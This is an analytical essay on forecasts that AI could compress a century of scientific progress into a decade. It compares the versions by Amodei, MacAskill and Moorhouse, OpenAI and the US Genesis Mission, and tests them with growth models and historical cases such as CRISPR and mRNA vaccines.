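# A century of scientific progress in a decade: what AI would have to do, and how anyone could tell

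## What the claim says and how its versions differ

"A century in a decade" is the hypothesis that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring as much scientific and technological progress in ten years as a hundred years would bring at the recent rate. That would be an average speed-up of ten times. Heads of AI companies and academic philosophers have proposed versions of it, and the US government has adopted a related but much milder idea as policy.

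The hypothesis is based on a thought experiment in which an AI system proves theorems that have stumped mathematicians for decades and designs better experiments than the scientists who run them. It also drafts better contracts than good lawyers, designs better bridges than good engineers, and does AI research that makes the next system arrive sooner. How much faster would human knowledge grow if such a system existed? The best-known answer is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei calls the system "powerful AI", which roughly means AI that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies.

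### Capability, quantity and pace

The thought experiment treats three claims as one. The first is about what a single system can do, the second is about how much of it anyone can run, and the third is about how fast the world's knowledge or technology then advances. Someone can accept the first and still doubt the other two, and much of the public argument goes wrong because people offer evidence for one claim as if it were evidence for another.

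Much of the evidence on capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) give the example of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, did barely better than guessing, but eighteen months later the best models outscored human experts. They add that this did not put those models close to replacing the experts, because GPQA does not test long chains of work or know-how that nobody writes down. A proof of a previously unproved theorem is better evidence than a test score because there was no answer to copy, but it is evidence about only one system and one problem.

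Quantity depends on computer chips, electricity and money. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure it as AI research effort, which is all the research-relevant thinking that AI systems are doing, counted as the number of remote human researchers needed to match it. A highly capable AI system can still add little research effort when hardware is limited. Suppose, using their round numbers, that a system matches a human expert in every respect and there is enough hardware for the equivalent of 100,000 such experts. The world has roughly ten million working researchers, so the system adds one per cent to the research workforce.

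The unit of this labour is usually the agent, an AI system that receives a goal and carries out many steps towards it without a person spelling out each one. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive described teams of up to 10,000 agents at work on hard problems, with computing power as the bottleneck. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole process because nobody can speed it up as much as the others.

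Bottlenecks also explain why the quantity of work can rise without a matching rise in the pace of science. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, Anthropic's Claude reportedly cut the drafting of clinical study reports at the drug maker Novo Nordisk from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That makes drafting about ten thousand times faster in calendar time, but the drug reaches patients perhaps ten weeks sooner, because the trial itself takes as long as before. Similarly, a machine that outperforms the lawyers in the thought experiment would matter a great deal to the economy, but it would speed up science only where legal work was holding science up.

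### The published versions

Amodei's prediction covers biology and medicine. He expects AI to compress the progress that human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up if 50 years become 5 or 100 become 10, but the ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5). The 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so the prediction doesn't give a calendar date.

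MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader claim. They ask readers to imagine everything that science and technology would produce by 2125, at roughly the rate of progress of the last hundred years, arriving within ten years. They think this is more likely than not in the decade after AI research effort matches human research effort, and in March 2025 they expected AI to reach that point within two decades. Their claim is about average progress across all fields. They write that a century's worth of development could arrive with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. That outcome would fulfil their claim but not Amodei's, although people often cite the two as one forecast.

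Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for AI and science, gave a smaller figure at a Cisco conference in February 2026. Buntz reports that Weil spoke of doing the next 25 years of science in the next five, so that people would have the science of 2050 in 2030. That is a fivefold average, and it usefully includes a date, though Weil phrased it as an "if". As support, Weil cited a series of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which GPT-5.2 had helped to solve that January. Terence Tao, who checked the solutions, called them the lowest hanging fruit. Later that year OpenAI had a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which cost $10 million according to a later headline in the trade magazine that published Buntz's report. That is a better example, but using it would still mean inferring the pace of science directly from AI's capability.

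The largest numbers are attributed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. EconoTimes reported that he said a year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, citing his appearance on the *a16z* podcast on 6 December 2026. His words as quoted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) are less specific. Altman said that once models are much smarter than people, intuition is a poor guide to what they can do or how fast, whether "a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". In a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a host mentions the thousand years first, asking how society could absorb that much invention in a single year. Altman also found it hard to judge how much research would slow down once it had to wait for results from the physical world. His remarks read more like an admission of uncertainty over a very wide range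 than a forecast he could be held to.

Amodei has also expressly doubted Altman's lower figure. In a passage that Lockwood quotes in reading notes on the essay, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". Taken literally, these positions are inconsistent. A thousand years of progress in ten years averages 100 per year, so at least one of those years would have to contain a full century of progress. The remark makes more sense as a doubt about the first year, before the pace has built up. Lockwood seems to read it that way, agreeing that AI will not go from nothing to everything overnight.

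The Genesis Mission has a much more modest goal. In November 2025 the Department of Energy (2025), in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, set out to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The proposed system is also different. The project's website, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, describes scientists working alongside AI and says the aim is discovery, "not automation". Darío Gil, the official in charge, repeated the goal in June 2026 and applied it to all of America's trillion-dollar-a-year research spending, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *DOE expects Genesis Mission to double R&D productivity over next decade* (2026). It is less clear what would count as a doubling. The think tank IFP, in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, wants Congress to require clarity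 about the concrete goals.

| Version | Field | Progress and period | Average speed-up | Start of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Biology and medicine | 50–100 years in 5–10 | About 10 | Arrival of powerful AI |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | All technology, on average | 100 years in under 10 | Over 10 | AI research effort equals human effort |
| Weil, in Buntz | Science | 25 years in 5 | 5 | Early 2026 |
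| Altman, in Sanders | Science and invention | 100 or 1,000 years "or something else"; one year in the host's question | 100 to 1,000, if in one year | Models much smarter than people |
| Department of Energy | US science and engineering | Twice the productivity within 10 years | At most 2, at constant effort | November 2025 |

The last column matters as much as the speed-up. Weil's five years have begun, so ordinary-looking progress in 2026 counts slightly against Weil's forecast. It counts against the forecasts by Amodei and by MacAskill and Moorhouse only if their starting conditions have already been met, which is open to dispute. The drawback of a movable start is that the forecast can be defended however long progress disappoints.

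The Genesis goal also differs from the others in what it measures, which is research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort. A century of progress could arrive in a decade even if productivity collapsed. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth model, research effort has to rise at least 600-fold over the decade to produce that much progress. If the thinking of AI systems counts as effort, each unit of effort would then achieve far less than it does today. A government that counted only dollars or human scientists would instead record a large rise in productivity.

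### What a tenfold average requires

To illustrate progress at ten times the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In that timeline, people first walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

Their illustration speeds up every event by the same factor, so the pace of history jumps to ten times normal on the first day and stays there. A gradual build-up is more plausible, and it changes the numbers a good deal. Suppose the pace of progress starts at today's rate and grows exponentially, so that after *t* years it is *e*^(*gt*) times today's. The progress that accumulates over ten years, counted in years at today's pace, is then

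(*e*^(10*g*) − 1) / *g*.

For this to equal 100, *g* must be about 0.36. The pace then grows by about 44 per cent a year and doubles every 23 months. By the end of the decade it is *e*^(10*g*), or roughly 37 times today's rate, and the world makes what is now a year's progress every ten days.

Most of the century's progress comes late in the decade. The first year brings 1.2 years' worth, which would be very hard to tell from an ordinary good year. The first five years bring 14 years' worth, and the final year alone brings 31. The pace takes more than six years to reach ten times today's. In the compressed history, the moon landing moves from mid-1929 to late 1932.

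The final pace needed to fit a century of progress into a decade depends on the path. If the pace rises linearly, it must end at 19 times today's. If it stays flat for five years and then grows exponentially, it must end at more than 85 times today's, because the second half of the decade has to produce 95 years' worth of progress. Weil's version, 25 years of progress in five, ends at about 14 times today's pace on a smooth exponential path. If American research productivity climbs steadily to double its present level over ten years, as the Genesis Mission intends, and effort stays constant, the decade yields a little over 14 years' worth of progress, a figure that someone who finds the century claim absurd could still accept.

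So it is hard to tell from early evidence by itself whether a century of progress is on the way. A measured speed-up of one and a half times would fit both the exponential path to a century and a single gain that then levels off. The difference is whether the pace keeps growing. Bottlenecks are also more serious than the headline figure suggests. A field whose laboratories could run at ten times today's speed, but never faster, would fall well short of a century if it took several years to reach that speed.

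### Where the positions part

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI research effort will grow so much faster than the human research workforce ever has that a century of progress will fit into a decade, even with steeply diminishing returns. Amodei argues that biology advances through a small number of discoveries made by a few very able people, and that many more minds of that quality could make such discoveries sooner. Some critics reply that the slowest steps in research, such as experiments, trials and construction, limit its pace, and that abundant thinking shortens these only a little. Others argue that AI could multiply papers, proofs and candidate drugs without making understanding or useful technology advance much faster.

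## The case from sheer quantity of AI research effort

If the technology of 2125 arrived within ten years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely, people and institutions would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a variant of its 1925 thought experiment, in which the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its historical schedule but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

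The century in question is an ordinary one, in which discoveries keep getting harder. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill said that people already allow for this when they picture 2125, and that without AI the next hundred years would be less impressive than the last. An ordinary century would also need many more researchers. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, or roughly fiftyfold over a hundred years. The argument is that AI could add far more effort than that within ten years.

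### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They multiply two trends in inference, which means running a trained model. They estimate that the price of inference falls around tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for inference also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a system that matches a human researcher costs a tenth as much to run next year, and there is 2.5 times as much hardware, then 25 times as many copies can run.

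The claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort compares a yearly rise of 2,400 per cent with one of 4 per cent. Doubling times give a better idea of the gap. At these rates AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast.

The hardware trend has held up. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that the total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how much text the world's chips could produce running an AI model of fixed size, and finds growth of 3.4-fold a year. The highest figure comes from a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year,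 while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The tenfold fall in cost needs more correction. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. (An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, but it used the price per token, which misses the longer answers that newer models write.) Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of the fall, and better algorithms account for about threefold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hardware trend already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the whole fall in price counts that improvement twice.

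One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own footnotes leads to a similar figure. They reason that making a language model twice as efficient to run takes four times as much effective training compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better algorithms. They estimate that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, which would make models only 3.2 times as efficient to run each year.

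A threefold annual gain from algorithms, multiplied by a 2.5- to 4.6-fold gain from hardware, gives about 8- to 14-fold growth a year, though the upper end may count some software improvements twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse would probably dispute this correction, since they consider even 25-fold an underestimate. This is because developers can use the same gains to run smarter systems instead of more of them, and in some fields an exceptional researcher can contribute as much as hundreds of ordinary ones.

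Prices at a fixed level of ability also don't show how expensive the best systems are. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, so the first systems able to do a researcher's job may cost too much to run in large numbers. That would delay the widespread use of AI researchers more than prevent it, as long as prices then fell as they have before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. The article also gives reasons to expect slower declines, including that very small models may never make good agents.

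The share of this capacity that will go to research is harder to predict. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it stays constant, but paying customers compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). However, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month. That growth can't last long, because it would multiply use 4,000-fold in a year, and it reflects AI research rather than science in general.

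### From effort to progress

A hundred times the effort would not bring a hundred times the progress. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of progress to research effort and to how much people already know:

*g* = *θ* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

Here *R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure as productivity. The pace of progress, *g*, is the yearly growth rate of *A*, and *θ* is a constant that sets the scale.

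The exponent *λ* represents "stepping on toes", the tendency of researchers working at the same time to duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If *λ* is ¾, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling the effort raises the pace by 68 per cent, and a hundredfold increase in effort raises it about thirtyfold.

The exponent *β* represents "fishing out": researchers make the easy discoveries first, so further progress takes more and more work. At the value of 2.4 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the pace of progress from a given research effort to less than a fifth. They take their values of *λ* and *β* from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant. Other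 pairs of values fit the same history, such as a *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 3.1.

### How much effort a century takes

The value of *β* doesn't affect the answer if today's growth is a steady state, meaning that effort rises 4 per cent a year and *g* stays constant. *R*^*λ* must then rise exactly as fast as *A*^*β*, so *g* equals 0.04*λ*/*β*. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, that is 1.25 per cent a year.

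Now set *R* and *A* to 1 at the start. The equation implies that *A*^*β* grows at a rate of 0.04*λ* times *R*^*λ*, and an ordinary century multiplies *A*^*β* by *e*^(4*λ*). So ten years bring a century of progress when

0.04*λ* × (the total of *R*^*λ* over the ten years) = *e*^(4*λ*) − 1.

The exponent *β* has dropped out because a higher value holds back the ordinary century just as much as the compressed one.

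If *λ* is 1, the right-hand side is *e*^4 − 1, or 53.6, and dividing by 0.04 gives 1,340. An ordinary century therefore uses as much effort as today's researchers would put in over 1,340 years. Fitting that into ten years requires effort to average 134 times today's level. When effort grows exponentially from 1 to some multiple *M*, its average is (*M* − 1)/ln *M*, which equals 134 when *M* is about 915.

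If *λ* is 0.5, the right-hand side is *e*^2 − 1, or 6.39, and dividing by 0.02 gives 319. The square root of effort then has to average 32 over the decade, and so end at 164. Effort itself ends at 164 squared, or about 27,000 times today's level.

| *λ* | Gain in pace from doubling effort | Rise in effort needed over ten years | Growth needed per year | Progress if effort rises 10^7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
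| 1 | 100% | 900-fold | 2.0-fold | 310 years |
| ¾ | 68% | 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | 280 years |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 220 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow about 620-fold, compared with 2,700-fold in the table. They assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which makes progress ten times as fast as today, and then grows 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace. If effort rises gradually instead, it has to reach a higher level by the end, because the early years contribute little progress. They acknowledge that the jump makes their figure somewhat low, and say that effort would have to double every year, which comes to about 1,000-fold over the decade.

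The last column of the table is their conservative case. It assumes that AI reaches parity with human researchers just when training runs can no longer grow, and that there is no software feedback loop (AI improving the algorithms that produce better AI). Inference hardware then doubles every year, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or 10^7-fold in ten years, which by their calculation brings more than 300 years of progress. They later call this increase "ten billion-fold", but their growth rates give ten million.

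This conclusion can hold even if the growth rates are far off. At *λ* = ¾, effort has to grow only 2.2-fold a year to produce a century of progress in the decade, well below the 8- to 14-fold that the 2026 figures suggest. If algorithms stopped improving at parity and hardware still doubled every year, the decade would bring about 80 years of progress. The conservative case would fall short of a century only if *λ* were below about 0.27, which means that doubling the effort would raise the pace by barely a fifth.

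The case does not hold under every assumption, though. If AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before, as MacAskill and Moorhouse remark, but the resulting growth of 24 per cent a year would bring only about 19 years of progress in the decade. Doubling the hardware every year is also a demanding assumption. Epoch AI puts the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49 per cent, and at that rate spending on chips would have to be about 19 times higher by the end of the decade to keep the hardware doubling.

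The form of the equation matters more than the values of its exponents. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if AI systems do the easily divided work first, until almost everything left is experiments that must be done one after another. They model this by replacing *R*^*λ* with the logarithm of *R*, scaled so that a small increase in effort has the same effect today as it would at *λ* = ¾. A 10^7-fold increase in effort then makes progress only 13 times as fast, even with no fishing out. They concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

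The case is weaker still, because the pace reaches 13 times today's only at the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily to its final level, the average pace is about seven times today's, so the decade brings 70 years of progress, less whatever is lost as the easier discoveries are used up. Seventy years of progress in ten would still be extraordinary, but it is a quarter of what the power law gives for the same effort.

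### Whether AI effort can replace human effort

These sums all measure AI effort in human researchers, on the assumption that twice as many copies of a system are worth twice as many people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is reasonable but open to disagreement. Copies of one model may well duplicate each other's ideas more than people with different educations do, which would lower *λ*. But they also cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent stepping on toes arises because a growing profession has to recruit less able people. That half would not apply to AI, because every copy of a model is as able as the first.

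A gap in what AI can do would be more serious than duplication. MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity as the point at which AI contributes as much as a doubling of the human research workforce would. AI could reach that point while people still did some of the thinking in every project, such as deciding which problem is worth pursuing. If people had to do a tenth of the thinking, today's researchers could supply it for at most ten times as many projects, however many AI systems did the rest. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. So growth in AI effort after parity would increase research proportionally only if AI could do practically all of the cognitive work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI at parity to be able to do "almost all" of it, but even a small share left to people could limit the number of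 projects.

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected parity mostly because of trends in benchmarks. AI systems matched experts on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours, and the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Extrapolating from this, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI might automate many month-long cognitive tasks within three to six years. They also pointed out that the test problems were self-contained and gave quick feedback, whereas researchers have to choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

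The argument does not depend heavily on the date of parity. Suppose AI starts at one per cent of human research effort, as in the earlier example. At 25-fold growth a year it closes that gap in about 17 months, and at the conservative fivefold rate in less than three years. A late start would therefore mostly delay the decade without changing what happens in it, unless the growth trends have ended by then. They may have, because they depend on spending that cannot rise at this rate for ever, and disappointing algorithms would probably discourage that spending too. The web version of the paper includes a warning that larger training runs may bring markedly smaller improvements.

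When 80,000 Hours asked for the best counterarguments, MacAskill said that AI able to do everything a scientist does may still be very far away, even if AI masters mathematics soon. He also thought the world might not want such an acceleration. Countries have held back from cloning humans even though no global government stops them, and many small restrictions could slow AI in a similar way. MacAskill expected pressure against any such barrier to grow as it became easier for a single country to go ahead alone.

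### The allowance for experiments

Research takes laboratories, equipment and waiting as well as thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking becomes less and less useful unless these grow too, and they allow for it by asking for ten times as much growth in AI effort, 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The reasoning behind the allowance splits research effort into cognitive labour, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*:

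*R* = *C*^0.7 · *P*^0.3.

The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of R&D spending in American data. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the rise needed in *C* is the earlier requirement raised to the power 1/0.7. At *λ* = ¾, this increases the requirement from 2,700-fold to about 80,000-fold, so the allowance should be thirtyfold rather than tenfold. At *λ* = 0.5, the requirement becomes about two million-fold. The conservative case still meets both requirements, and at *λ* = ¾ it produces roughly 170 years of progress.

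The weaker part of the calculation is the 0.7. Labour's share includes the wages of people who pipette samples, build apparatus and look after animals, and AI without a body can't do those jobs. When Rob Wiblin raised the point about pipetting in an interview for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill answered that it didn't fit his impression of research, and cited an estimate that labour accounts for 80 per cent and capital for 20. But that estimate doesn't separate manual from mental labour either. If mental labour's share were below about 0.49, the conservative case would fall short of a century of progress at *λ* = ¾. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the 0.7 could instead be too low, because AI might also use reasoning to avoid some expenses that now count as capital.

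Whatever share is chosen, their formula is also generous in implying that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways this might happen. AI researchers could re-analyse existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. Where experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. People could move from thinking jobs into running experiments, often many at once, and robots could take over later.

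Their best evidence that computation can replace laboratory work is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They estimate that experimenters would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. They add that the predictions leave out details that matter for drugs and do not fully explain why a protein folds as it does. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of structures that experimenters had already worked out, and many fields have nothing comparable.

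So the replies are more convincing in fields with good data or reliable simulations than in fields where the answer depends on waiting. MacAskill gives the example of diet, where an ideal trial of how early eating habits affect lifespan would take 70 years. His and Moorhouse's claim can still hold if some fields are this slow, because the century of progress they describe is an average across all fields.

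## The case for a compressed century in biology

Many experiments in biology, like those on diet, are slow because they have to wait for cells to grow or animals to age. A forecast about biology alone can't average in faster fields, yet Amodei predicts that biology will speed up roughly tenfold. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century". His argument depends less on the total amount of research effort than MacAskill and Moorhouse's does, and more on how biologists make their few most important discoveries.

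### What would start the clock

Amodei defines powerful AI by six properties. The systems of late 2026 have some of them.

| Property | What Amodei requires | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | In mathematics and some narrow tasks |
| Interfaces | Uses everything a remote worker can (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with more skill than the best humans | The interfaces, but not that level of skill throughout |
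| Autonomy | Works alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary | For hours and sometimes days, but not dependably for weeks |
| Physical reach | Has no body, but can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Only where the equipment is already automated |
| Number and speed | Millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human | The speed; chips limit the number |
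| Cooperation | Copies work separately or together, as people would | Large teams on some problems |

Models already had the necessary speed in 2024, when Amodei pointed out that they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. They were further from the necessary autonomy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 per cent reliability. Later models can do longer tasks, but weeks of dependable work is a much harder standard to meet.

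AI is still better at some biological tasks than others. Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that latch on to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and that 22 to 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Engineers have historically spent months on each target, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Claude needed more help to diagnose rare diseases. Its usual approach differed substantially from a clinician's, according to Anthropic's *Accelerating scientific research*, but it performed well after researchers interviewed an expert and taught it the method step by step.

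In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that powerful AI clearly did not exist yet (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for another year or two. By his account, then, the 5 to 10 years had not begun by the middle of 2026.

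### Where more intelligence helps

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would happen next. One is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and the other is that data and social obstacles would leave it with little to add. He looks for the truth between them by adapting the economic idea of marginal returns. The marginal return to intelligence is the extra progress a little more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same. It can be small when something else is in short supply, just as another pilot adds little to an air force that has run out of planes.

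In the most rigid case, progress equals the smaller of two quantities, intelligence *I* and everything else *X*:

*P* = min(*I*, *X*).

Extra intelligence then raises progress one for one until *I* reaches *X*, and adds nothing after that. Amodei thinks real research is more flexible than this, but he lists five factors that could be *X*.

One limit is the speed of the outside world, because cells and animals develop at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Intrinsic complexity also limits prediction, especially in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only ten days. Humans impose constraints too,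 such as laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, physical laws set fixed limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

Some of these limits loosen with time. AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might develop a cell culture that makes the mouse unnecessary. Amodei therefore expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less later.

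The main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity, and they are connected. Amodei, who once worked on measuring proteins in bulk, says such data often don't show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. Many biologists conclude that AI can analyse their data but can't improve it. Amodei answers that they are thinking of a tool for analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents better ways of measuring.

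### From one discovery a year to ten

Amodei estimates that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. Most are techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, which edits genes. He also lists mRNA vaccines, which carry instructions for cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, and CAR-T therapies, which reprogramme a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

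He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Very few people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill more than random search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. The successful projects were often afterthoughts with little money, so ingenuity seems to have been scarcer than funding. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. At ten discoveries a year, biology would make 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, instead of in 50 to 100 years.

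Estimating progress from the rate of discovery requires a further assumption about how discoveries contribute to progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of all progress, their rate rises tenfold, and the rest of biology continues as before. If the two halves add up independently, progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years' worth. If instead every advance needs a discovery followed by development, and the two stages used to take equal time, the time per advance falls only to 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of what it was, and progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

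Amodei avoids this problem by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the discoveries. That assumption holds only if the follow-up work speeds up too. Some of Anthropic's projects target this part of research. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes a plan to use AI agents for the "unglamorous work between discoveries", such as analysing and annotating data, because this work can stretch a project into years.

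### Three discoveries as a test

CRISPR, which bacteria use as an immune system, is Amodei's main example of a discovery that came late. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The dates are about right, but for most of that time nobody knew what CRISPR was for. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported a repeated sequence in bacterial DNA that they couldn't explain. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between such repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested a defence against infection. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to aim the system's cutting enzyme at a chosen sequence.

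Only about seven of the 25 years passed between the first good clue and the tool. More or better researchers might have shortened those seven years considerably. Before that, part of the obstacle was a lack of data, because nobody could match the sequences to viruses until the databases held enough viral DNA. CRISPR therefore depended on sequencing, which is another of Amodei's examples.

The opportunity also looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. In 1990 the repeats were one of many unexplained features of bacterial DNA. A million AI biologists could have thought about all of them, but would still have needed a lot of laboratory work to find out which mattered.

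The history of mRNA vaccines fits the argument better. Katalin Karikó struggled for years to win funding for mRNA research before she and Drew Weissman reported in 2005 that a chemical change stops synthetic mRNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Better judgement among funders might well have brought that discovery forward. However, the vaccines also needed tiny fatty particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and chemists spent many years developing those, largely for other drugs.

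Sequencing supports one of Amodei's premises and counts against another. Frederick Sanger, who devised the method that dominated the field for decades, already had a Nobel Prize for his work on proteins, so the same person did make two major discoveries. But the first human genome took an international project 13 years and roughly $3 billion, so money and organisation mattered as well as ingenuity. All three histories make it plausible that more talent would have sped up progress, but they don't establish a factor of ten, which Amodei himself calls a guess.

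AI has begun to produce more direct evidence. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Claude discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new gene-editing mechanism. If it proves useful, it will be the kind of discovery Amodei's argument depends on, though CRISPR took years to go from mechanism to tool. The diabetes drug metformin offers another test, because biologists are still not certain which molecule it mainly acts on (Anthropic, *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench*). If AI could settle this from existing data, that would suggest the field had lacked insight more than experiments.

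Amodei told Patel that he was 90 per cent confident of powerful AI within ten years. Apart from wars and other upheavals, his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental discovery "like CRISPR". A computer can check a proof or a program quickly, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting it right, but it may take years to show that a new idea in biology is valuable. He expects skills learned on easily checked tasks to carry over to those that are hard to check. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, is more doubtful that models trained on known answers will generate the right new questions.

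### Why ten years and not one

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time. Each experiment has a minimum duration, and researchers have to repeat the cycle of design and testing a minimum number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. More AI systems allow more projects to run in parallel, but they can't shorten any single series of experiments below the minimum time these cycles take.

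The history of CRISPR gives a rough estimate of how many dependent steps fit into a century. Getting from the first sighting in 1987 to the 2012 tool took about four steps that depended on one another: finding the match with viruses, proving immunity, discovering a second RNA molecule that the enzyme needs, and showing that the cutting could be programmed. At that rate, a century has room for a chain of about 16 steps. Fitting them into ten years would leave seven or eight months for each, enough for many experiments on cells and some on animals, while fitting them into one year would leave only 23 days for each.

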